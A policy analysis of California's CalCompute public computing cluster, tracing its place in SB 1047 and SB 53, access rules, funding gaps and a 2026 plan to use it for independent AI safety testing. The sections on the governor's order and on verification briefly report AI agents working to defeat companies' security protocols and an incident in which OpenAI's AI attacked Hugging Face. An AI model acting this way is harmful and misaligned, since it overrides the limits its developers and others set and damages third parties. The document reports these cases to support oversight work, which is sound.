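Efficiency gains will quickly make the four-year figure out of date. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that a high score does not always mean a model is useful, but the price of a given level of performance is also falling, faster than for any other transformative technology in history, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, which is close to Nesov's guess about the new methods of 2026, a job that takes the cluster four years today would take 16 months if it started a year from now and less than two months if it started in three years.

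These trends make a small cluster more powerful than the training example suggests, but they also make it less important to criminals, who need so little computing. Puri estimated what it would take to run disinformation botnets, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion schemes with small open models. If such models are good enough for the job, ten aging Nvidia V100 chips, which sell for a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be more than enough for any of these campaigns. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, researchers altered a drug-discovery system in 2022 to look for poisons, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. The five best-resourced developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A criminal with $1,000 can rent some of the rest, and so has little reason to apply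 for research access to a public cluster.

The cluster would make the most difference to projects that are too expensive for an ordinary person but that a cloud company would rent machines for without hesitation. A job of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the 2,000-chip cluster for about two weeks and cost about $2 million commercially, at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Britain has offered larger awards of 1.4 million chip-hours, which would supply about 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions. An award of this size might be enough to specialize an open-weight model in virology or hacking. Most applicants would have excellent reasons for requesting one, such as designing vaccines, but these are the awards where a mistake by the managers could matter.

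### Chips without the companies' models

Public compute frees researchers from depending on companies only for some kinds of test.

| What a researcher wants to do | Is a public cluster needed? | Is the company's permission needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question a released model through its usual service | Rarely | Yes, through an account the company can close |
| Examine or retrain an open-weight model | Yes, if the model is large | No, apart from any license terms |
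| Look inside a closed model | Only if the company lends the weights | Yes |
| Test a model before its release | Rarely, since the company can run it | Yes |
| Find out how a company uses AI internally | No | Yes |

Most people who test closed models do so by sending them questions. The model runs on the company's machines, so researchers pay usage fees and may need hardly any chips of their own. The Assembly committee notes in its analysis that independent experts cannot examine a closed model's inner workings. A public cluster would not change that.

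A company's cooperation can reveal a lot to outside evaluators, but the company can still keep much of it from the public. In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable motive, especially for anyone who worries about a race. But the redactions left readers unable to check the assessment for themselves, and access to 2,000 free chips would not have changed that.

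Companies have started to offer outside evaluators more access. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, 机器之心 reports. These evaluators could test powerful models before the public knows about them, which no academic on a public cluster could do. But both commitments are voluntary. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A legal right of access would do more than a public cluster to help outsiders test the most powerful closed models.

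The cluster would still be useful alongside such a right. Researchers could use it to develop effective tests for auditors on open-weight models, without waiting for anyone's consent. Students could practice on those models before a company gives them access to its own. If companies ever had to hand over weights for examination at a neutral site, a public machine would be an obvious place to do it, though it would need much better security than an ordinary university cluster.

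### What access rules would cost

The advocates compared CalCompute to a library, but the managers of a public cluster would have to ask some users about their plans, which librarians don't do when someone borrows a chemistry textbook.

Identity checks are the easiest rule to add, because people already have to apply to use CalCompute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks modeled on those in banking, in which a provider records the customer's identity, the organization's ultimate owners, its key staff and the planned use of the machines. A professor could pass in minutes. An informal community group might have no legal owner to name, and someone studying bias in a state agency's software might not want to tell the state in advance. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that such checks on cloud customers would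 conflict with privacy rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes refusing unverified users only above a certain amount of computing power. CalCompute could do the same, so that a student could run a small project without much paperwork.

One advantage of usage limits is that managers can enforce them by counting chip-hours and getting a warning when a user nears the limit, without inspecting data or code or judging anyone's motives. On the assumptions above, a limit of 100,000 chip-hours would supply about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. It would take 700 such awards to reach 10^26, so no single user could come close to training a frontier model, but one award would be enough to repeat the small retraining job 800 times. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures takes more computing than any of the harmful campaigns in the study, so a limit low enough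 to stop those campaigns would also prevent that work.

Project review can catch dangerous projects that a compute limit would miss, such as a plan to train a model on dangerous viruses using only 50 chips. But reviewers would have trouble telling safety research from research that simply makes models more capable, and applicants could describe one project and run another. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log the user, chip-hours, model and data for every job, so that auditors can tell what the machines were doing. They warn that companies could get around a basic version, and estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. A public cluster could keep similar logs, though users would lose some privacy. Review would also take time, require applicants to show unpublished ideas to possible rivals, and favor people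 who are good at writing proposals. It makes sense to save full review for very large jobs and for subjects such as pathogens and hacking.

Strong security is expensive and annoying. Researchers who work with dangerous models may need machines that are cut off from the internet, in rooms that only approved staff can enter. These restrictions would rule out most remote work and perhaps many foreign collaborators. They would also make results harder to share, which defeats part of the purpose of public research. If the managers put such work in a separate section of the cluster, everyone else could work normally, but the section would need its own staff and would sometimes stand idle.

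The managers could also reserve time for safety research, though neither bill required this. A fifth of the 2,000 chips would provide about 3.5 million chip-hours a year, enough for 70 projects of 50,000 hours each. People working on dementia or wildfires would wait longer, and some applicants would start calling their work safety research to get chips sooner. Reviewers could discourage this by asking which specific danger a project would help detect or prevent, and by checking the answer against the logs before renewing the award.

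## Did joining the two goals help or hurt SB 1047?

CalCompute probably helped SB 1047 a little in the legislature and did nothing to save it from the veto. There is modest evidence that CalCompute widened the bill's coalition, but poor evidence that it answered the charge that the safety rules would protect the largest companies. There is good evidence that the fight over safety caused the CalCompute proposal to fail.

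### What the co-sponsors gained from each other

A bill that only restricted AI developers would have been easy to portray as an attack on one of California's most successful industries. With CalCompute in the bill, safety groups could say that they also wanted more people to take part. When the bill was introduced, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* as saying that it would reduce severe risks while making AI innovations accessible to academics and startups. In June 2024 the Action Fund praised the bill for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Both statements treat wider access as a welcome addition,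 without explaining how it would make AI safer.

Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice endorsed the cluster more directly. She told the Assembly committee on June 18 that the bill would "establish a public computing cluster to democratize transformative innovation", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She also complained that a handful of companies were shaping her generation's future without its consent. Economic Security California Action could have made the same complaint, and their shared distrust of the largest companies probably made the alliance easier.

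Joining the two goals put the economic group's proposal in a famous bill. Small technology bills often fail without drawing attention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) mentions one from the previous year, SB 398, which would have had the state study how advanced technology could improve public services but never got a hearing. SB 1047 had national press coverage and endorsements from two of the world's most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

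In return, Economic Security California Action argued for the safety rules. Its witness at the June hearing was Ari Kagan, the founder of a startup that made donation software for nonprofits. Kagan used the allotted two minutes to warn about risks to the electric grid, another pandemic and an "AI Chernobyl", and did not mention CalCompute. Kagan also wanted to "level the playing field", but meant that the law should bind every leading developer so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones.

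Economic Security California Action's press releases changed in the same direction. In February the group led with CalCompute. In May, when the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, it praised the safety measures first and then described CalCompute (Economic Security California Action, 2024). In August it gave the two goals roughly equal space. Its statement on the veto, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), was mostly about safety and the power of the technology industry, and named CalCompute only in the subheading. By then almost all the criticism was aimed at the safety rules, so the group had to defend them to save CalCompute.

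### How Wiener joined the two goals

Wiener told the June hearing that the bill's purpose was "twofold", and he put competition and innovation ahead of reducing risk. He called CalCompute an "equalizer" for people who could not otherwise get enough computing power.

His main argument was that the two halves of the bill would affect different people. A few companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to take precautions, while startups, researchers and community groups would get help. On that description, the two goals don't conflict, at least until a startup grows large enough to train a covered model.

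Wiener's office had also argued in February that people will adopt a new technology widely only if they trust it to be safe and to suit their needs and values. In this argument, the safety duties would address the first condition, and CalCompute would address the second by letting communities help develop AI. This is a reasonable case for wanting both policies, but it doesn't show that they belong in one bill, because a community group could build a useful model on a public cluster whether or not OpenAI had to test its own.

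### The charge that safety rules would protect large companies

Opponents said that SB 1047 would make the industry more concentrated, which was the very problem CalCompute was supposed to reduce.

The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, told the Senate in March that the bill "will limit competition and slow innovation". Its main complaint, which both committees quoted, was about derivative models, which developers make by modifying existing ones. The spring version of the bill exempted derivative models from most duties, so a startup would have had few obligations if it modified a leading company's model, but many more if it trained an equally large one from scratch. The association predicted that fewer companies would build original models and that the existing leaders would become even more important.

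The safety duties would have given startups an incentive to modify existing models rather than train their own, though probably a weak one. Most startups already had to modify existing models because training one cost so much more. A startup that could raise $100 million for a training run was unlikely to abandon the plan because of the safety duties alone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, warned on March 26 that the bill was so vague that few people might understand how to comply, leaving only the corporations "with the most money" able to function. The bill's definition of a safety incident, for instance, included the undefined term "unsafe behavior". A large company can pay lawyers to interpret such a phrase, but a small one may avoid any work it might cover. The foundation also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions turned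 out to be wrong. Its criticism of the drafting was fair, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also found some of the language "arguably overly vague".

Other opponents worried about open-weight models, which many startups and academics adapt because they cannot afford to train their own. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) told the Assembly committee that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and that this would especially discourage open development. A witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company conceded that the bill would not cover its current models, but feared that small firms would lose access to the large models they build on. The witness added that the company might itself spend $100 million on training one day.

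The Assembly committee's staff supported the bill but identified a problem that makes this argument stronger. In the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on what the staff estimated as 200,000 tokens. The ratio is

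13 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 10^5) = 65 million.

A tiny amount of retraining might undo a developer's precautions. Companies that keep a model on their own machines can monitor customers who retrain it and cut them off. Open-weight developers lose that control when they publish the weights, so the same duty would have been harder for them to meet. Safety advocates could reply that this is why releasing a dangerous model's weights deserves extra care, and that the bill required reasonable precautions rather than a guarantee.

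The bill's opponents also included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and two members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, according to California Compute, a coalition that now campaigns for the cluster. The coalition says opponents feared the bill was too broad and could stifle open-source development. Li, a Stanford professor, wrote that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). Her concern for AI startups was partly personal, because her own startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, enough to pay for a training run above the bill's threshold.

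### Did the replies work?

Wiener first pointed to the bill's threshold, saying that the "vast majority of AI startups" would have "zero new duties". This answered the claim that the bill would directly burden ordinary startups, but the threshold would not help a small firm whose supplier stopped releasing open-weight models.

Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill, gave the Assembly committee an estimate that testing took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. At $3 million, testing would add 3 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.3 percent to that of a $1 billion run. The newcomer would pay proportionally more, as the opponents' argument predicts, but 3 percent would rarely decide whether a company trained a model. The estimate leaves out audits, lawyers and the risk of being sued.

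Wiener thought the opponents' real objection was the risk of being sued. He replied that people could already sue developers under ordinary law, and that the bill's own liability was much narrower because only the Attorney General could bring a case. But when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said no, so the bill would have added to the liability developers already faced.

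Wiener also kept changing the bill. He told the hearing that he had published an outline in September 2023 to invite comments but had received few until about April 2024. After that he met with large and small technology companies, venture capital firms, academics and advocates. He refused requests from some people in the AI field to require government licenses or make developers liable even if they had acted reasonably. Legislators removed the disputed safety exemption in June and softened the bill again in August.

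The changes won over some critics, but not the main business groups. Anthropic eventually said the bill was good on balance, according to the joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Daylami told the June hearing that the latest amendments did "very little" about CalChamber's main concerns. After the veto, CalChamber still said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Registered opposition grew from nine organizations in the Senate committee's April analysis to 19 in the Assembly committee's June analysis. Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, according to California Compute.

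CalCompute gave supporters a good rhetorical reply to the charge that SB 1047 favored companies like Google, because it would give startups computing power. But opponents were complaining about legal risk and compliance costs, and a public cluster would have reduced neither. As more organizations accused the bill of harming competition, it lost much of its competition policy. By August, CalCompute was only a plan for a report, and the bill no longer included the pricing rule, which Wiener had told the June hearing would give startups "a shot" at getting computing power.

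Several people who favored public computing, or might have been expected to, did not accept CalCompute as an answer:

- The Chamber of Progress praised the inclusion of CalCompute, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and opposed the bill anyway.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute. It wanted the state to fund the cluster fully and keep it free of secretive contracts with the companies it was meant to compete with. In June the foundation still supported the bill only if he amended it.
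- The Senate committee's staff quoted Li's complaint that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent" to explain why California needed a cluster. Four months later Li was a leading opponent of the bill.

CalCompute did not persuade these critics, who had more reason than most to like it, though it may have reassured some legislators who never explained their votes.

### Was CalCompute hidden in the bill?

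CalCompute got far less attention than SB 1047's safety rules. Natalie Foster exaggerated when she wrote in CalMatters in January 2025 that it had been "hidden in the bill", because Wiener's office announced it in the first paragraph of the February 2024 press release and both committees described it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee divided the bill into six elements and put CalCompute last. In June, the Assembly committee's analysis mostly covered amendments, and its main news about the cluster was that Wiener had promised to move it into the state's university system. At the hearing, three Assembly members questioned the witnesses about the danger of waiting, the cost of testing, staffing and lawsuits, but not about CalCompute.

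Journalists also concentrated on safety. The Los Angeles Times headlined its story on the veto *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and KQED's headline, *California Blinks*, described a bill "Aimed at Catastrophic Harms". The podcast Computer Says Maybe interviewed Teri Olle about CalCompute but called the cluster a "lesser known part of the bill". LAist, a Los Angeles public media outlet, gave it more prominence in August, listing it second among the bill's provisions.

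The bill's supporters also came to say less about the CalCompute cluster. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave it one sentence in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The co-sponsors' joint release on the veto did not mention it, and neither did Newsom (2024) in the veto message.

| Date in 2024 | Document | Place of CalCompute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Economic Security California Action, press release | Main subject |
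| February | Senator Scott Wiener's office, press release | First paragraph, after safety |
| April | California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysis | Last of six elements |
| June | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysis | End of the summary, little discussion |
| August | Senator Scott Wiener's office, press release | One sentence |
| September | Economic Security California Action, veto statement | Subheading |
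| September | Newsom, veto message | Not mentioned |

This pattern makes it hard to believe that CalCompute was decisive. It may still have affected the outcome, since a provision that nobody objects to can win votes without attracting attention.

### Did CalCompute widen the coalition?

CalCompute almost certainly brought in Economic Security California Action, which had little other reason to co-sponsor an AI safety bill. It also appealed to Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, who said in the February release that the bill was reasonable and that he was excited by its support for academic research and startups.

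Other supporters who backed the bill because of the cluster are harder to find. The Senate committee's April analysis lists 41 supporting organizations, including the three co-sponsors, and most are AI safety groups or small technology companies. Apart from the Economic Security Project's own affiliate, none is known mainly for fighting monopolies. If the bill's economic half had been a strong attraction, more such groups would probably have been on the list. Hinton and Bengio, whose endorsements Wiener used repeatedly, talked about the dangers of AI and the need for safeguards.

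By September the coalition was much broader. The joint release listed several unions, including SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, along with the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community Foundation, more than 180 artists and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies. Unions and community groups are more natural allies of an economic justice organization than of a safety research center, so Economic Security California Action may have helped recruit some of them. But they also had their own reasons to distrust AI companies, and the release did not give each supporter's reasons for joining. Economic Security California Action could also have recruited groups through its contacts, even if they cared nothing about CalCompute.

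The final votes suggest that the bill would have passed the legislature without CalCompute. The Assembly approved it by 49 to 15, according to Wiener's office, or by 48 to 16, according to California Compute. Both counts total 64 votes, so one member may have changed sides after the first count. The bill needed 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly, so it would have failed only if at least eight supporters had withheld theirs. The final Senate vote was 30 to 9, with 21 needed. Nothing in the public debate suggests that CalCompute won over enough legislators to change either result, though it is possible.

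A wider coalition could still have helped after the governor vetoed the bill, because the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. That takes 54 votes in the Assembly, five or six more than the bill had received. The legislature did not attempt an override before the November 30 deadline.

### Did the safety fight sink CalCompute?

Putting both goals in one bill legally tied CalCompute to the safety rules. A California governor can strike individual spending items but has to accept or reject the rest of a bill as a whole, so Newsom could not have signed the part about CalCompute and vetoed the safety rules.

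In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected only to the bill's safety rules. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He shared the opponents' fear of holding back innovation, but did not say that the bill would entrench large companies.

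Newsom's first objection was awkward for Wiener, because the threshold Newsom criticized was also Wiener's main protection for startups. Lowering it to cover smaller models would have imposed safety duties on many more startups and universities and made the charge of entrenchment much stronger. Industry groups had made both complaints in the spring. A coalition led by CalChamber said the bill failed to address small but malicious models, while the Chamber of Progress said it would discourage new models. After the veto, Wiener remarked that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

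A law regulating dangerous uses of AI might have answered both of Newsom's objections, since it could cover a small medical model and exempt a large one that writes poems. But it would have done less about the risks the safety groups cared about most. Someone who steals a model to build a weapon will not follow rules about high-risk uses, so the developer has to take precautions before the theft.

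Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't give in his public message. Olle blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Industry groups lobbied hard, but that doesn't show whether they changed Newsom's mind or merely agreed with him. Neither Newsom's message nor Olle's explanation includes CalCompute as a reason for the veto.

The early history of SB 53 also suggests that the cluster was not the problem. In April 2025, when that bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* listed no registered opponents. By September, legislators had added duties for large developers, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed SB 1047, opposed SB 53 too, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported it. The comparison is imperfect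 because businesses had little reason to fight an unfunded study. A proposal to spend several hundred million dollars on a working cluster might have drawn opponents of its own.

Nobody can tell from one vetoed bill whether CalCompute would have done better alone. It might have passed easily in 2024 as a small, uncontroversial research bill, or it might have ended without a hearing, as SB 398 did. Foster blamed the safety debate for overshadowing CalCompute, but also credited SB 1047 with advancing it. The safety rules would probably have been vetoed even without CalCompute, since every objection in Newsom's message would still have applied.

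## Who has paid for CalCompute, and what is it now for?

California has not funded CalCompute. An independent group is writing the report that SB 53 assigned to an official consortium, and has asked donors for $13,700 toward the work. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the official consortium, recommended building CalCompute at AI developers' expense so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. CalCompute's advocates had wanted the cluster to serve a much wider public.

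### Why SB 53 passed

The Secure AI Project, which works on laws to reduce severe risks from AI, joined Encode and Economic Security California Action in 2025, so two safety groups and one economic group again backed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed TechEquity Action, which focuses on the technology industry's effects on workers and renters, among the supporters. Few such groups had appeared on SB 1047's early list of supporters.

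The safety half of the bill had changed much more than the economic half, and Newsom had helped change it. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most powerful models. Their draft report in March 2025 urged lawmakers to make companies more open about how they build and operate AI, CalMatters reported. Over the following months, legislators added disclosure duties to Wiener's new bill, SB 53. Newsom later wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 built on the experts' recommendations. He would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had asked for.

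The industry also found the new duties easier to accept. The main ones applied only to developers with large revenues, so opponents had trouble arguing that SB 53 would crush startups.

CalCompute probably made little difference to the outcome. It gave Economic Security California Action a reason to stay in the coalition, and it cost the state nothing unless legislators later chose to fund it. A governor who disliked the idea could sign the bill and then leave the cluster out of the budget. In the 2026 order, Newsom described SB 53 as a law "addressing frontier AI trust and safety" without mentioning CalCompute.

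### The missing money

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, months after the state adopted that year's budget, so the 2026–27 budget was the first regular opportunity to fund CalCompute. California's governor proposes a budget in January, legislative subcommittees go through it in the spring, and the governor revises it in May. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), the budget omitted CalCompute during the May review.

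CalCompute may never have been in the budget. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on April 23, lists one request for carrying out SB 53. The Department of Technology wanted a permanent manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, mainly to review the law's definitions each year and report on them. Five days later, the Assembly Budget Committee's *Agenda Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (2026) listed the same request. Neither agenda has an item for CalCompute, though both cover the Government Operations Agency. Someone could have raised it at another hearing, but these were the obvious places.

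The official consortium would have been cheap because its members are unpaid and can claim only their expenses. A sum like the Department of Technology's $360,000 might have paid for a decent report, and the state could have found that much. The governor's May revision projected $16.8 billion more revenue over three years than the January budget had, according to the California Budget Center's *First Look* (2026), although the Center warned that federal cuts were costing California billions. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Appendix 1 All Spending Tables* (2026) shows that the revision also proposed $12 million for the Museum of Tolerance and $1.5 million for a University of California program called First Star Academy.

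CalCompute was more likely a low priority than too expensive. Officials may also have expected that a report on how to build a cluster would lead to a request for the hundreds of millions of dollars the cluster would cost.

California does pay for public infrastructure when its leaders want it. The same Assembly agenda describes a $3.873 billion state-owned fiber network that local internet providers will be able to use to reach homes. By March 2026 the state and its partners had built 46 percent of the planned 8,137 miles, but only 423 miles were ready for connections, and the project was going to miss its December deadline. The state also had to search twice for a company to run the network because too few qualified companies responded the first time. CalCompute would be far smaller, but a similar delay would hurt it more because chips become outdated much faster than fiber.

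### A consortium without an appropriation

In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of the cluster's supporters, was preparing for an official consortium. On its website, the group invited people to apply for nomination to one of the consortium's 14 seats. It explained that officials could not appoint anyone until the legislature provided money.

The money never came, so the supporters formed their own group, the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that they already had the necessary connections and that the agency "gave us their blessing". In an appeal for donations, the group makes clear that it is not a government agency but calls itself simply CalCompute, so a reader could easily mistake it for the body described in the law.

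| | Consortium described in SB 53 | 2026 CalCompute Consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the members | Secretary of Government Operations (8), Speaker of the Assembly (3), Senate Rules Committee (3) | The group itself |
| Who belongs | Nobody yet | Researchers from seven California universities, and others including Empire AI |
| Money | Needs a state appropriation | Has asked donors for $13,700 |
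| After the report | Dissolves | Hopes to keep an up-to-date map of the state's computing power |

The agency's approval did not make this group the official consortium. By the coalition's own account in the spring, official status required an appropriation and appointments by three authorities. Yet the funding appeal says the group has the expertise and "the mandate" to change the field. The group may well have the expertise, but the law gives the mandate to a consortium that has not been formed.

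Romo told StateScoop that "we need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology". SB 53 would have added a little by letting the legislature's leaders choose six of the 14 members of the state's consortium, including three from organized labor. Californians' elected officials did not choose the members of Romo's consortium, but if Romo and the others had waited for the state, nobody would be writing the report.

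They are seeking only $3,700 on the crowdfunding site Manifund for AI language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power for researchers who lack it. At $3 per chip-hour, $10,000 buys about 3,300 chip-hours. A public cluster with 2,000 chips would provide that much in an hour and 40 minutes.

As of December 1, the group was still preparing its report. It planned to finish its analysis of existing resources and costs in September, its work on governance in October and the rest in December, and deliver the full report by January 1, 2027. The state's list of reports due to the legislature includes one on CalCompute from the Government Operations Agency, with the same deadline. The August 2026 version of that entry, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows no filing. The agency's deadline isn't binding without an appropriation, but the agency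 could still adopt the independent group's work or send it to legislators.

### What the independent report has to work out

Romo told StateScoop that the report will show which agencies, cities, universities and communities have computing power, who still needs it and how they might share it. That information could be useful even if California buys no chips. A university could lend a nonprofit machines that sit idle at night, though long queues at public clusters elsewhere suggest that few good machines are idle.

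The hardest financial question on the group's list is when owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them. Suppose that a chip costs $50,000 to buy and install, including its share of the building, and lasts five years. Suppose also that power and staff cost $0.50 an hour, whether or not anyone is using the chip. There are 43,800 hours in five years, so owning costs

50,000 ÷ 43,800 + 0.50 = $1.64 an hour.

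Renting a chip costs $3 an hour, but only for the hours used. Owning one costs $1.64 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, so owning is cheaper if the chip is busy more than 55 percent of the time (1.64 ÷ 3). If newer chips make it useless after three years, the cost of owning rises to $2.40 an hour and the threshold to 80 percent. A popular research cluster could be that busy in either case, but one that reserved machines for emergencies or kept a secure section for dangerous models might not.

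The group may find it hard to answer such questions neutrally. It says in the appeal that it will measure its success partly by "generating momentum" for the legislature to fund and build the cluster. If renting, or spending the money on staff and training, turned out to be better on the numbers, the group would have to argue against its own campaign. SB 53's consortium would have faced some of the same pressure, since its job was to design CalCompute, but its labor representatives and outside experts would not necessarily have been supporters.

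The group plans to examine some of the dangers, including whether anyone could abuse the platform. It also wants to use some of its rented computing power to test how well open-weight models resist misuse, and to prevent a small group from controlling the cluster.

### A cluster for testing AI

The Government Operations Agency published its paper, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November. Newsom had commissioned it in a September order, citing apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The agency took advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to design regulation for AI.

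*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) opens with the most dramatic proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These are recommendations, not law. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Newsom has promoted them as a blueprint for state legislation.

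CalCompute has a supporting role in the plan. According to StateScoop, the agency recommends a publicly owned and operated cluster that could give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced systems, check whether safety measures work and look for security risks. SB 53 allows this use but doesn't require it. A state agency has now endorsed CalCompute and requested funding for it, as its advocates had wanted for more than two years, but for a reason their first press release barely mentioned.

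The paper builds on SB 813, a law by Senator Jerry McNerney that Newsom signed in September 2026. The law requires the agency to certify "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). These are outside bodies with the technical skill to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for their independence. Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

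Under this arrangement, a developer pays the organization that examines its models, much as a public company pays its financial auditor. This gives the verifier a reason to please the developer, who might hire someone else after a harsh review. State certification can help by removing verifiers who go too easy on developers, but only if officials can recognize a review that was too lenient.

Verifiers can also depend on developers for their tools. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models while investigating an incident in which OpenAI's AI had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. It was good of OpenAI to help with an investigation of itself, but an investigator should not have to rely on the generosity of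 the company it is investigating.

A public cluster could reduce this dependence in some cases. At $3 per chip-hour, $400,000 would pay for about 133,000 chip-hours, which a 2,000-chip cluster could provide in under three days. METR could have used those chips to run an open-weight model to help sort through the evidence, if the model was good enough. METR would still have needed OpenAI's records of what happened.

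### What would the surcharge raise?

The agency recommends funding CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to verification organizations. If developers paid for 20 reviews a year at $3 million each, a 10 percent surcharge on the $60 million in fees would raise $6 million. That would cover 2 million chip-hours at commercial rates, or about 230 chips running all year. The $3 million figure is near the top of the range that METR's Chris Painter gave legislators in 2024 for testing a model.

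That would be a useful machine for safety researchers, and far more than any Californian nonprofit could expect to raise from a funding appeal. But it would provide little computing power to each user if shared among the state's universities, startups and community groups. At $6 million a year, the state would need almost seven years to pay for something like Beta, the $40 million machine that New York brought online in August. A higher rate or more thorough reviews would raise more money. Oversight throughout a model's development, which the agency also wants, could cost developers far more than $3 million each time.

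If verification were optional, a developer could avoid the surcharge by skipping the review. Johnson reports that the paper recommends mandatory outside testing, so SB 813 apparently does not already require it. Legislators would therefore need to make testing compulsory before they could count on the money. They might also have to wait for the state to certify the verifiers, which could take until 2028. After that, a steady surcharge could pay for replacing old chips, but the state would have to pay for the first machines some other way.

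A compulsory surcharge is also a safer source of money than the donations that SB 53 allows, because a company that disliked a researcher's findings could stop donating to the cluster but could not refuse to pay the surcharge. Developers might still lobby legislators to lower the rate.

California's tax rules could influence how CalCompute spends its money. The state constitution treats most charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature, but it exempts some, including those that cover the reasonable cost of inspections and audits. A surcharge that paid for testing AI models might qualify, but one that paid for a startup's chips or wildfire research would be harder to defend. Legislators without a two-thirds majority would therefore have a strong reason to limit CalCompute to safety work.

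Newsom will not be governor when they decide. The 2026–27 budget was his last, and his successor has to propose the next one in January, within days of the CalCompute report's due date.

### What safety testing leaves out

Romo supports the agency's recommendations, especially those on transparency and independent testing, but told StateScoop that safety is "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He thinks communities need "some kind of sense of control" over the companies that build advanced AI. He said many of the people his group interviewed, who included researchers, students and business owners, felt helpless.

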